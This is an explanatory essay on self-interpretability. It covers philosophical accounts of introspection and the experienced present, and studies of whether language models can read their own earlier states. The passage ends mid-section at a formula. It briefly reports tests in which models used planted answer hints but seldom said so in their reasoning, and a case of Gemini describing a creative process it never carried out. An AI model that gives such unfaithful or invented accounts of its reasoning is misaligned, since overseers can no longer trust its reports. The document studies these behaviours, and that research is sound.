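# Self-interpretability: access to one's own earlier thoughts and how it affects error

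## What it means for a mind to read its own earlier states

Self-interpretability is a system's ability to describe accurately the internal processes that produced its behaviour. It is part of a wider subject, which is how much access a person or machine has to its own recent thoughts and actions, and whether that access changes the mistakes it makes. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied these questions in people. In the past few years, researchers have also studied them in language models, AI systems that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

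Someone adding 47, 86, 29 and 64 in her head gets 133, then 162, then 226, and each new total tends to make her forget the one before. If she works on paper, she can write each running total beside the column, where it stays. If the phone rings after the third number, she may still remember the total when she comes back, or she may look at what she wrote, or she may add the first three numbers again.

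Suppose also that she had added wrong and got 152 instead of 162. If she remembers or reads that figure, she is right about what she had thought, but her final sum is ten too low. If she adds again and gets 162, her final sum is right, but she is wrong about her own past if she thinks 162 is the figure she had before the phone rang.

### Introspection and privileged access

In ordinary speech, a person "introspects" when she wonders why she left a job last year. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that few philosophers would drop. Introspection must yield judgments about mental states, concern only one's own mind, and be about something present or just past. You may know that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but not by introspection alone; at most you can introspect your current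 memory of it. How far back "just past" reaches depends on the length of the specious present, the short stretch of time that people experience as now.

Other conditions are disputed, including that introspection be direct and that it take some effort. Of these, the detection condition matters most for earlier states. It requires that a mental state already exist before introspection picks it up. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a person who silently tells herself that she is now saying "haecceities of applesauce" to herself, without knowing beforehand how the sentence would end. She makes the statement true by saying it. Nobody can make a report about an earlier state true in this way, because the state was over before the report began. If detection takes any time, even introspection of the "present" reaches a state that is already a moment old, so there is no sharp line between introspection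 and very short-term memory.

Introspection is learning about one's own current or just-past mental states by a route not open to others. Privileged access is the claim that one is better placed than others to know one's own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides it into two claims, that this knowledge is unusually secure and that one gets it by a method nobody else can use. Hunger is the stock example, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses it to explain the idea for machines. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to go by your face or your words.

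The two parts need not occur together, since a private method could be unreliable. Gilbert Ryle argued that we know ourselves better than others do mainly because we are always present to observe ourselves. To rule out that explanation, we have to compare the agent with an outside observer who has the same evidence. The agent has privileged access to a state if it knows that state better, or with less effort, than such an observer could.

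### Ways back to an earlier state

The woman with the column of figures had three ways of recovering her total, and each can fail differently. A state that is still active can fade, or the next one can overwrite it. A record, a stored trace that the agent can consult later, holds only what went into it, and other people can read or alter it. Reconstruction means inferring what one must have thought from general knowledge of oneself and the situation. It works well when one behaved as usual and badly when one slipped, so it is least reliable for the states one would most like to know about. Someone who reconstructs without noticing may also confabulate, that is, give a sincere but false account of her own past or reasons, as experiments on people's explanations of their choices have shown.

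It also matters whether one is trying to recover a thought ("I had 152"), an action ("I wrote 152 next to the 29"), or a cause ("I forgot to carry"), because access to one is weak evidence of access to another. The usual basis for doubting introspection is the 1977 work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who doubted people's access to causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they allowed that people know their current sensations and attitudes with near certainty.

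Self-interpretability concerns whether a model can report what causes its choices. The term comes from *Self-Interpretability* by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices about things such as condos and refrigerators. Randomly drawn weights for attributes like ceiling height determined each choice, and the training data never included the weights. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the answers correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights inferred from the models' choices. Without the training, the correlations were .10 and −.01. Reporting these weights goes beyond predicting one's own output, which a model could do by computing the answer internally and then stating it.

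But the models never made a choice and reported on it in the same context (the text a model can read at a given moment), so they had no particular past decision to look back on. Instead, they knew about a standing tendency. An agent uses this kind of knowledge to reconstruct its past decisions, and it could have a great deal of it without having access to any earlier state.

### What a language model keeps

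Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer the model does two things. It first mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, an operation called attention, and then a small network, the MLP, works on each position separately. In the notation of DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*:

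$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ stands for the numbers, called activations, at position $i$ as they enter layer $l$. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention draws only on position $i$ and the positions before it. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and starts on the next position.

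Attention uses three further lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes them as what the token seeks, offers and contributes. The query acts like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the contents behind the label. The model compares the current query with the keys of all earlier positions and takes most from the values whose keys match best. It computes keys and values from the activations at each layer, and *InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives the formulas as $\mathbf{k}_t^{\ell} = \mathbf{W}_K^{\ell}\mathbf{h}_t^{\ell}$ and $\mathbf{v}_t^{\ell} = \mathbf{W}_V^{\ell}\mathbf{h}_t^{\ell}$, where $\mathbf{h}_t^{\ell}$ is the activation at position $t$ and the $\mathbf{W}$s are fixed by training. Every later position will need these keys and values, so the system stores them in the key-value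 cache. The model fills the cache for the whole prompt in one pass, then adds an entry at every layer for each new token.

A model that has written half an answer can therefore use the tokens, including any chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), and the cache. Most of the other activations are no longer available.

A decoder-only language model can draw on its earlier processing directly. The keys and values at layer 20, for example, are computed from whatever the model had worked out at that position after nineteen layers, and later positions can attend to them without going through the word the model wrote. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that later tokens leave the earlier states unchanged, and that the cache together with the new token is enough to compute the next output exactly. People have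 often claimed that a model cannot, even in principle, reach its earlier processing, because between one token and the next it forgets everything but the text, and that its reports about its own thinking are therefore guesses from its own words. This misdescribes the mechanism, as does the recent, related claim in Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* that the only continuity in current models is a textual record the system rereads at each step.

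A model can still read its earlier states if someone deletes the cache, because running the same full text through the same model recreates them. Zakharova asks a different question, whether there is a persisting subject to do the introspecting, and she grants that models may have rich internal representations. Her argument about subjects may still hold, but it can no longer rely on the claim that the text is all there is.

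The channel leaves out the last layer's output, which the model uses to compute its probabilities for the next token. This output gets no key or value of its own, so its only direct trace is the token the system picked.

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether five models use the channel. They gave each model a secret code followed by filler text, let it keep only the latest 512 cache entries, and asked for the code just after the code's own entry had dropped out of the cache. Any remaining information about the code had to be in the entries of later tokens. There were four candidate answers, so chance was 25%. Two small Qwen models scored 32% and 47%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82%, Mistral 7B 97% and Muse Glimmer 100%. When the definition of the code was longer and the code was eight positions further outside the cache, Mistral and Glimmer still scored 89% and 96%, while the Qwen models were close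 to chance.

All five models have a path along which the information could travel. With $L$ layers and a window of $W$ entries, a state can in principle depend on tokens $L(W-1)$ positions back, which is 16,352 for 32 layers and 512 entries. The Qwen models lost the code almost at once. The two models that did best are also the two whose designs include sliding windows, but five models are too few to show that this is the cause. The experiment shows that cached states carry information about more than their own tokens, and that models differ greatly in how well they use that information. However, the code came from the prompt and was not one of the model's own thoughts.

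Models may not learn to use the channel for introspection. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that models spend most of their training predicting text that others wrote, where a good model of people is more useful than a good model of oneself. A model trained for one introspective task might learn a trick that serves only that task, and training gives it little incentive to connect the "I" in a text with its own activations. These arguments concern incentives, and they weaken once developers train a model on its own output. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, suggests that looking back would help a model notice a prefill, which is text that someone else has placed in its turn as if the model had written it. The model could work out afresh what it would have said, which is reconstruction, or consult the cached trace of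 what it was about to say, which is closer to reading a record. Experiments that inject concepts into a model's activations try to tell the two apart.

A written chain of thought is a record that the model and anyone else can read, but the reasoning it records may differ from what led to the model's answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

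### A thin definition and a thicker one

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a deliberately light definition of introspection. A model's self-report counts if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. In one of their two test cases, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had not done this, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the whole account to imitation of human writers.

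The other case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the system picks each token. When asked to estimate whether its temperature was high or low, a Gemini model at a low setting answered "relatively low" and gave the consistency of its recent responses as the reason. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had shaped the text, which in turn had shaped the answer.

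Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, and he correctly reports that he has a fever. The fever caused his report, by way of the thermometer, but he has not introspected, since anyone in the room could have read the same number. Their stricter definition requires introspection to yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

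The clause about effort matters because anyone with a copy of a model can in principle probe every number in it. A machine therefore has no states that are private in the way hunger seems to be, but it can have a way to read its own states that takes less effort than an outsider would need.

Song and colleagues then tested the temperature case on four GPT and Gemini models. They asked each model to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence at a temperature setting from 0 to 2, then to judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second study, the models judged their own temperature no better than they judged one another's.

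The first result is more damaging. In the second, nobody beat the random baseline, so it gives little evidence about who has the advantage. It does suggest that these reports fall short of even the thin definition, which also requires accuracy. Temperature is also an awkward thing to test, because it acts only after the network has computed its probabilities. A model could still detect it by noticing that the system kept picking tokens to which the model had given low probability. An outsider with only the text would lack those probabilities, so privileged access to temperature is conceivable, though the tested models showed no sign of it.

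Others have proposed looser and stricter definitions of introspection. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, require only that a system represent its own current mental states in a way it can use to control its behaviour as it goes. Lindsey prefers the more demanding definition and also requires the model to register the fact about its state internally before or while reporting it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue for a similar addition. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could be reliable, need little computation and be causally well connected to the state it reports, without any self-monitoring.

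The thicker definition is better for judging how good a system's access is, because it distinguishes access from clever reading of public evidence. But it is too narrow for studying errors, because it excludes cases where the system has no advantage over an outside observer. A woman who checks her pencilled totals may catch a mistake even though she has no advantage over someone looking over her shoulder. The same is true of a language model that rereads its own chain of thought.

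An agent's access to its earlier states raises two questions that have to be answered separately. The first is how good that access is. The second is what good, poor or missing access does to the build-up of errors, including whether the agent catches its mistakes, carries them forward, or makes new ones because it has lost track of what it was doing. Language models are unusually useful for studying the second question because an experimenter can edit or delete a model's record of its past steps and then run the same task again, which is not possible with human memory.

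## William James and the length of the experienced present

How far back introspection reaches depends on the length of the specious present. Most later writers start from William James's account of it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James took the term from E. R. Clay, the pen name of E. Robert Kelly, a Boston cigar manufacturer who had published a book on psychology in 1882.

Clay observed that when a bar of a song ends, all its notes seem to the listener to be in the present, although the first ones are over. He called this stretch "specious" because it is a piece of the recent past that passes for the present. James agreed, writing that the present we experience "is no knife-edge, but a saddle-back", with some breadth on which we sit and look backward and forward in time. In his example, if one thought takes in the items A to G, the next takes in B to H, and the one after that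 C to I.

James also argued that to notice one thing following another, a person must have both in mind at once. Suppose someone hears A and then B, and nothing of A remains when B arrives. She has had two experiences in a row, but no experience of B coming after A, because neither experience contains that fact. James wrote, "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." He suggested that we can have both in mind because activity in the brain dies away gradually, so traces of the last few seconds overlap with whatever is new.

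He also imagined a mind without any such overlap, whose consciousness would be like a glow-worm's spark, lighting one point and leaving everything else dark. He thought such a mind might still behave sensibly if the mechanism behind its thoughts produced them in a rational order. It could make a suitable speech while aware only of the word it was saying, or choose the right policy without ever seeing its full grounds for the choice. James doubted that such a mind could lead a highly developed practical life, but he found it conceivable. So he did not think that losing access to one's earlier states must lead to mistakes.

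### Where James's twelve seconds came from

James based his figures on experiments from Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Germany. Listeners heard a series of sounds and had to grasp it well enough to tell it from a longer or shorter one. Wundt found that they could do this with twelve sounds at intervals of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, or 3.6 to 6 seconds in total. His pupil Dietze found that they could do it with up to forty if they divided the sounds into five groups of eight or eight groups of five. James multiplied forty by 0.3 seconds and concluded that the core of the specious present is "probably the dozen seconds or less" that have just gone by. He placed a vague fringe around this core and put the whole at no more than about a minute.

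According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, James misdescribed these experiments, because they measured how accurately people could recall a series after hearing it. Dietze's results support this criticism. When listeners grouped the sounds only in pairs, their limit fell from forty sounds to sixteen, or from twelve seconds to less than five at the same pace. Memory commonly depends on grouping, but it is hard to see why grouping sounds differently should shorten the experienced present by more than half.

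James may have used the term "specious present" in two senses. The broad sense covers whatever one can still easily recall from short-term memory. The narrow sense, which became standard in the twentieth century, covers only the period within which one directly experiences change. Twelve seconds is a reasonable figure for the broad sense but far too long for the narrow one.

### Primary memory and memory proper

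In his chapter on memory, James distinguished two ways of having the past in mind. One is primary memory, the awareness of something that has not yet left consciousness. In an example he borrowed from the physiologist Sigmund Exner, a person absorbed in her work does not hear the clock strike, but she can still count the strokes if her attention shifts to them just after they stop. The trace of the strokes disappears within a few seconds unless she attends to it.

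Memory proper is knowledge of something that has left consciousness and returned. James thought that to remember an event, a person has to think of it as past, give it at least a rough date, and take it to be part of her own experience. A copy of the original experience is not enough, just as a clock that strikes today does not remember striking yesterday, however similar the two sounds are.

If the phone rings once and stops while the woman is adding her column of figures, her total of 162 may still be in primary memory. If she talks for five minutes, she has to recall it, and on James's account nothing in the recollection guarantees that it is right. A remembered event and an imagined one can differ only in that belief accompanies the remembered one. This would explain how people who confabulate can be sincere, since they believe the imagined event happened.

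James also thought that people can knowingly use a state of mind in later reasoning only if they remember it. But he allowed that a state they don't remember may still have determined what they did. An agent can therefore act for a reason and have no access to it even a moment later.

### Comte's objection and Mill's reply

The French philosopher Auguste Comte denied that a mind could observe its own thinking. He argued that a thinker cannot divide into two people, one who reasons and another who watches. If she stops reasoning to watch, she has no reasoning left to observe. John Stuart Mill replied that she can observe it a moment later, through memory, while the impression is still fresh. He thought we get most of our best knowledge of our own thinking this way.

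James thought that Mill had the practical truth, but he also granted Comte's main point. A feeling must already be past, if only by an instant, before anyone can name or judge it, so introspection is always retrospection. Even saying "I feel tired" is a different state from the tiredness. Saying it considerably alters the tiredness felt an instant before and briefly weakens it.

James thought introspection was fallible. The philosopher Franz Brentano had held that nobody can doubt that a mental state is just as he inwardly apprehends it. James answered that if having feelings were enough to know them without error, babies would be infallible psychologists. A psychologist also has to name, compare and classify her mental states, and she can make mistakes in doing so, as she can about anything else. James's examples of what people can get wrong include the order of feelings that follow one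 another quickly, whether two feelings are exactly alike, and the motive for an action. He thought the only safeguard was to let later observations correct earlier ones.

James divided the stream of thought into "substantive parts", where it rests on an image or a conclusion, and "transitive parts", where it moves from one to the next. Transitive parts are harder to observe. If we stop one to look at it, it is no longer a movement, and if we wait for the conclusion, the conclusion drowns it out. He compared the attempt to "seizing a spinning top to catch its motion". In the woman's sum, the totals are substantive and the carrying is largely transitive. If James is right, she should remember a wrong total better than the slip that produced it. He relied on his own introspection and took no measurements, but an experimenter could test this prediction.

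### Is the just-past perceived or remembered?

Mill and James both assumed that something of a thought survives long enough for us to inspect it. Philosophers still disagree about what survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) groups their views into three models, which differ, for example, over what happens when a listener hears the note *do* followed by *re*.

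On the cinematic model, experience is a series of stills. When *re* sounds, the listener hears only *re* and remembers *do*. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held a similar view, and concluded that strictly speaking nobody sees a body move without the help of memory. Barry Dainton objects with an example. Five people stand in a row facing a tennis match with their eyes shut, and each in turn opens them for an instant. None of them sees the ball move. Reid can answer that one person having five glimpses is different, because she remembers the earlier ones. His critics reply that memories are much fainter than the movement we seem to see.

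On the retentional model, each experience is momentary or nearly so, but its content covers a stretch of time. The best-known version comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. He thought that each moment of consciousness contains a primal impression of what is happening now, a retention of what has just happened, and a protention, or open expectation, of what is about to happen. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) describes retention as the "still living" presence of an impression that is now past, and contrasts it with recollection, in which one explicitly represents a past event. Retention is close to James's primary memory. On this view, the listener is still conscious of *do* as something past when she hears *re*, so she does not have to recall it.

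Many current defenders of the idea that a nearly instantaneous experience can contain a feeling of duration argue that a representation need not share the properties of what it represents. For example, the word "red" can stand for red without being red.

On the extensional model, the experience itself takes time. *Do* and *re* are successive parts of one experience, and the listener perceives both. In 1897 the psychologist William Stern rejected the assumption that only simultaneous contents can belong together in consciousness, calling it a "dogma". This left open how such experiences join up, since a listener who hears *do-re* and then *re-mi* seems to hear *re* twice. Bertrand Russell answered that the two experiences overlap and share a single *re*. Simon Prosser doubts that the extensional model is really a separate view. He writes that he cannot tell, in his own case, what it would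 be like for two experiences at different times to belong together, unless he was simply keeping the earlier one in short-term memory.

James wrote in support of both of the last two models. He claimed that we feel an interval as a whole, which fits the extensional model, and that we must have A and B in mind at once, which fits the retentional one.

The choice between them affects whether people are right about their own recent experience. In an experiment by Geldard and Sherrick (1972), devices on the arm gave five very brief taps at the wrist, five at a point further up and five at the elbow. People felt a series of evenly spaced taps travelling from wrist to elbow. They reported feeling the second tap above the wrist, although every tap up to then had landed at the wrist.

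Rick Grush, a retentionalist, proposes that people first feel the second tap at the wrist, then the brain revises its estimate and they remember only the revised version. Dainton, an extensionalist, suggests that the brain takes a moment to settle on one version before producing any experience. If Grush is right, people are wrong about what they felt a fraction of a second earlier, whereas if Dainton is right, they are wrong about the taps but right about their experience. They would say the same thing in either case, so asking them cannot settle who is right. Grush objects that the delay Dainton needs would slow down all perception.

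### Why estimates of its length differ

Modern estimates of the specious present are mostly much shorter than James's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists philosophers' estimates of about 0.3 seconds (Galen Strawson), half a second or less (Dainton), and one to one and a half seconds (Michael Lockwood). The early twentieth-century psychologist Vittorio Benussi arrived at 0.75 seconds from experiments with very brief visual displays. Paul Fraisse gave an upper limit of about five seconds, and Ernst Pöppel two to three.

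The longer figures generally come from measuring something other than the experienced present. Pöppel's evidence includes findings that people can accurately reproduce durations of up to about three seconds, group the clicks of a metronome into units of about 2.5 seconds, and see an ambiguous drawing switch between its two interpretations about every three seconds. These findings don't show that people directly experience three seconds as a whole. The encyclopedia suggests testing this by clapping three times, a second apart, and asking yourself at the third clap whether you are still hearing the first.

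These findings are weak even as evidence of a general three-second rhythm in the mind. White (2017), in *The three-second "subjective present"*, reviewed eight lines of research and found that most of the results did not fit such a rhythm. For instance, when people reproduce durations, their errors seem to grow steadily, with no clear break at three seconds. A 1930 study by Woodrow did find that the variability of people's responses jumped, from around 8 to 10 percent for durations up to two seconds to about 16 or 17 percent for longer ones, where participants said they were guessing. But later experiments that gave people a second task to do at the same time had conflicting results.

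White concluded that the brain combines information over many spans, from about 0.1 seconds for visual motion to about 0.7 seconds for a spoken word, and that the amount of information matters more than the time. This fits the drop from forty sounds to sixteen that Dietze found. If White is right, it may be a mistake to look for a single length of the experienced present.

Writers still disagree about how long the experienced present lasts. *Physical Time Within Human Time* (2022) gives the opening four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which last about three seconds, as an example of a single experienced present. Dainton replied in *Commentary: Physical time within human time* that this is implausible if the present is one unified experience, and that one second, "probably less", is more accurate.

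Part of what James counted as present may also be memory. Psychologists now use the term sensory memory for a store that holds perceptual information for up to about a second, though most of it decays within a quarter of a second. It could explain how Exner's listener counts the strokes of the clock. In *The perceived present*, White argues that the contents of this store belong to the past. His evidence is that people shown a complex display for an instant insist that they saw more than they can now remember, so they locate the missing part in the past. (Whether they really experienced more than they could report is a question that Ned Block's distinction between experience and access addresses.)

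### Does a short present make self-knowledge poor?

Mill argued, in reply to Comte, that introspection need not be confined to the specious present. If he was right, we can observe our earlier thoughts rather than having to guess at them, even if the experienced present lasts only about a second. The woman who got 162 a few seconds ago may still know perfectly well what she got, although that moment is outside the specious present on every modern estimate that takes the term narrowly.

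By contrast, Pockett (2003) concluded in *How long is "now"?* that "now" normally lasts anywhere from about ten milliseconds to several seconds. It can therefore be long enough to include a report of what is in consciousness, which in her view makes it feasible to study experience through people's descriptions of it. But a report can come after the present it describes, as long as a good enough trace of the earlier state lasts until the person has formed the report. The quality of memory over the next ten seconds therefore matters more than whether the present lasts half a second or four seconds.

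People can also be wrong about what falls within the experienced present. James noted that when signals follow one another very fast, people can be sure that the signals were not simultaneous and still get their order backwards. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further, arguing that people make large mistakes even about experience they are having now, such as how much of their visual field is clear. He suggests that we may know even our recent thoughts badly. Disputes over James's metaphor of a stream of consciousness may be an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness* reports that Strawson calls the metaphor "inept" because he finds consciousness full of breaks, and that Daniel Dennett also considers discontinuity one of its most striking features. Unless people's minds differ a great deal, at least one side is wrong about a feature of experience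 that they can observe at any time.

If Schwitzgebel is right, people misjudge even their current experience, and a longer present would not fix that. However, his best examples concern the general character of experience. A person could be very bad at judging how sharp her peripheral vision is and still reliably know whether she had just thought "152" or "162", which is what she needs to know to catch a mistake in a sum. Experiments that ask people about decisions they made a short time ago measure this kind of knowledge directly.

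### The comparison with a language model's context

A few writers have applied James's ideas to language models. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) asks what time would be like for such a system if it made sense to call it conscious at all. Its experience might be confined to the present instant, like James's glow-worm spark, or cover a short span, like his saddle-back, with Husserl's three parts. At each step, a model can draw on everything in its context, so the information available to it extends beyond the present instant. But James and Husserl were describing experience, and access to earlier text does not show that a model experiences anything as just past.

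The comparison also fails because, on James's account, a just-past impression fades fast even if one attended to it, while a transformer has no built-in tendency to favour recent text. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes small transformers, with about 13.7 million parameters each, that were trained with fading added. The most recent words stayed fully available, and the influence of earlier ones fell off with distance. These models learned language better than ones without fading, but they were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

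*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) draws a similar contrast. The brain has to spend energy to keep a thought active across a delay, whereas a transformer's past is "a perfectly preserved list of integers". This description leaves out the earlier processing stored in the key-value cache, but the list does not degrade during a delay.

It is also unclear what units to use. *Large Language Models Live in Time*, an essay its author labels "wild brainstorming", discusses Joe Carlsmith's suggestion that a model's time might be better counted in tokens or in passes through the network than in seconds. The model's context is the same whether a user takes a minute or a week to reply. The essay also describes chain of thought as a temporary history that lets a model "remember" its own logic from a few sentences earlier. This doesn't quite match either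 of James's two kinds of memory, because the history is a written record that someone else can change before the model reads it.

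## Ned Block on experience and access

People who briefly see a crowded display often insist that they saw more than they can name afterwards. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) accepts these reports. He argues that the word "consciousness" covers several different things, and that a person can experience something without being able to use it in thought or speech. If he is right, people cannot report some of their earlier experiences because they never had access to them, rather than because they forgot them.

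### Four meanings of one word

Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as hearing a trumpet or having a headache. Block thinks no one can define it without circularity, so he points to it with examples. He calls a state access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Speech is the least important of these, because Block wants chimpanzees to qualify. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* draws attention to the word "poised", which for Block means being disposed to do something in a certain way. A thought can therefore be access-conscious even when nobody is asking about it.

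Block separates both experience and access from monitoring consciousness, which is awareness of one's own states. Theorists have described this awareness as inner perception, internal scanning, or a thought that one is in a certain state, reached without observation or inference. Block defines self-consciousness as having a concept of oneself and being able to use it to think about oneself. A chimpanzee that sees a spot of paint on its forehead in a mirror and tries to wipe it off may be showing self-consciousness. Block thinks that dogs feel pain whether or not they have a concept of themselves, and that a laptop can scan its own states without feeling anything.

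When the woman adding her column of figures uses 162 to work out the next total, 162 is access-conscious. If she thinks "I've got to 162", she is also monitoring, which is closest to what philosophers call introspection. She can correct a wrong total without monitoring, just by comparing it with a fresh addition. But to know that *she* made a mistake, she has to know that the earlier total was hers.

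### Blindsight and the drill

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and makes them guess whether it was vertical or horizontal, some of them reliably guess correctly, which is called blindsight. Patients don't use the information unprompted. In an example Block takes from the psychologist Anthony Marcel, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area.

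Several writers concluded from blindsight that experience must have the function of making information available for reasoning and action. Block objects that blindsight patients lack access as well as (he assumes) experience, and that the missing access is enough to explain why they don't reach for objects in their blind field. The lack of experience might cause the lack of access, but blindsight alone does not show that it does.

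Block makes the same complaint about the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's account of patients who could walk or drive home during an epileptic seizure but could not make new decisions. Penfield called them unconscious. Block points out that they steered around obstacles, and so presumably saw them, but had clearly lost the ability to think and plan.

Block separates access from experience by imagining a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself about what is in his blind area. The thought that there is a horizontal line there simply occurs to him, much as some people just know what time it is. He can reason from this and act on it, but he has no visual experience of the line. Block knows of no real case, and he takes this as a sign that experience and access are in fact closely related.

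Block gives an everyday example of experience without access. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. Block thinks you were experiencing the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. A sceptic can answer that your brain registered the noise without any experience, and that at noon you began to hear it and found a trace of the last few minutes. Block admits that he is relying on introspection here. That introspection is a judgment made at noon about what the morning was like, and the accuracy of such judgments is in doubt.

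### Sperling's letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling published experiments in which he flashed groups of letters for about 50 milliseconds. When he showed nine letters in three rows of three, people typically said they could see all or most of them, but they could report only about half. Sperling then sounded a tone immediately after the letters disappeared. A high tone meant the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. People could now usually name every letter in whichever row the tone indicated, but afterwards they could usually name no others.

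Sperling's display had twelve letters in three rows of four. People named four or five letters without a tone, but when a tone indicated one row, they named about three from that row. They did not know beforehand which row it would be, so information about all three rows must have outlasted the display, and about nine letters must have been available. The advantage shrank as Sperling delayed the tone, and it was gone within about a second.

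Almost everyone agrees that the brain briefly holds more than people can report, but there is disagreement about whether people experience it. Block says that when he does the experiment he sees all or almost all the letters at once, as specific shapes rather than a blur, and that others say the same. The results with the tone show that their brains did have this specific information, so he sees no reason to disbelieve them. Yet they can get only four or five letters into a form they can use in speech and reasoning. If they are right, people experience more than they can access at one time, which philosophers call "overflow". In 1995 Block only suggested this. He noted, for example, that people have to name letters one after another, and that some way of answering all at once might change the result.

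Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett replied in 2011 that no experiment could confirm an experience to which the person has no access. Suppose a surgeon disconnects the colour-processing area of a patient's brain from the rest but leaves that area active. The patient says he sees no colour. Anyone who thinks activity in this area is enough for experience has to say that he is experiencing colour but cannot know it. Nothing the patient says or does could confirm or refute this.

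On their view, Sperling's participants had access to the gist of the display, rows of letters, and mistook this for seeing each letter. A 2009 study by Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues supports this view. When the researchers slipped false letters into a similar display, people often still believed they had seen only real ones.

Block answers that overflow does not require experiences that nobody could ever access. A tone would have made any one of Sperling's letters reportable, but people lacked the capacity to report all of them together. This answers the objection based on the imagined surgery, but it is a weaker reply to the point about gist, because people who fail to notice false letters are at least poor judges of how much detail they saw.

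Ian Phillips made a different objection, also in 2011. Experience at one moment can depend on what happens slightly later, as when taps at the wrist and elbow feel like a series travelling up the arm. The tone might work in the same way, so that someone who hears the high tone sees the top row distinctly because of it and never sees the other two rows in that detail.

An experiment that Block had been using since 2007 makes this harder to believe. Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme showed people eight rectangles, then a blank screen, then the rectangles again, one of which might have been turned. People could keep track of six or seven of the eight if a pointer marked the relevant rectangle during the blank interval, compared with about four if it came too late. The pointer worked even a second and a half after the first display had gone, far longer than the delay over which the taps affect one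 another. But the pointer could also have been selecting from an unconscious trace. The experiments measure how much information survives, so Block still has to rely on people's reports to conclude how much they experienced.

### What it takes to check an earlier state

To correct a mistake deliberately, a person has to use the earlier state as a premise, such as "I had 152, and it should be 162." Being usable as a premise is the first condition in Block's definition of access. If he is right that experience overflows access, people have many experiences that they can never check, however vivid. A second after the flash, a participant in Sperling's experiment cannot find out whether she misread a letter in a row she did not report. The person who notices the drill at noon can check more, but only because the noise is still going on and some trace of the last few minutes remains.

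The superblindsighter, however, could correct himself as well as anyone. He could remember judging the line to be horizontal, judge it again and compare the two judgments, without any visual experience of it. So on Block's account, good access to one's earlier states implies nothing about whether one experienced them.

Some philosophers reject Block's distinction between experience and access. Church (1995), in *Fallacies or analyses?*, suggests that a phenomenal property may just be a property to which we have a special sort of access. Clark, in *Access and Qualia*, argues that in at least one kind of case we cannot conceive of the access without the experience. Block allows, in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1996), that the two concepts may pick out the same thing in the brain, as "water" and "H2O" do. Even if experience turns out to be a form of access, checking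 and correcting a mistake still depend on access.

### Looking for accessible representations in Claude

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work largely on their own, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Baars presented this as a theory of experience, but Block answered that it was a model of access.

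In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported evidence that something similar had developed in Claude during training. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for internal states that Claude was disposed to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one position would change the last layer's activations there and at later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

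$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

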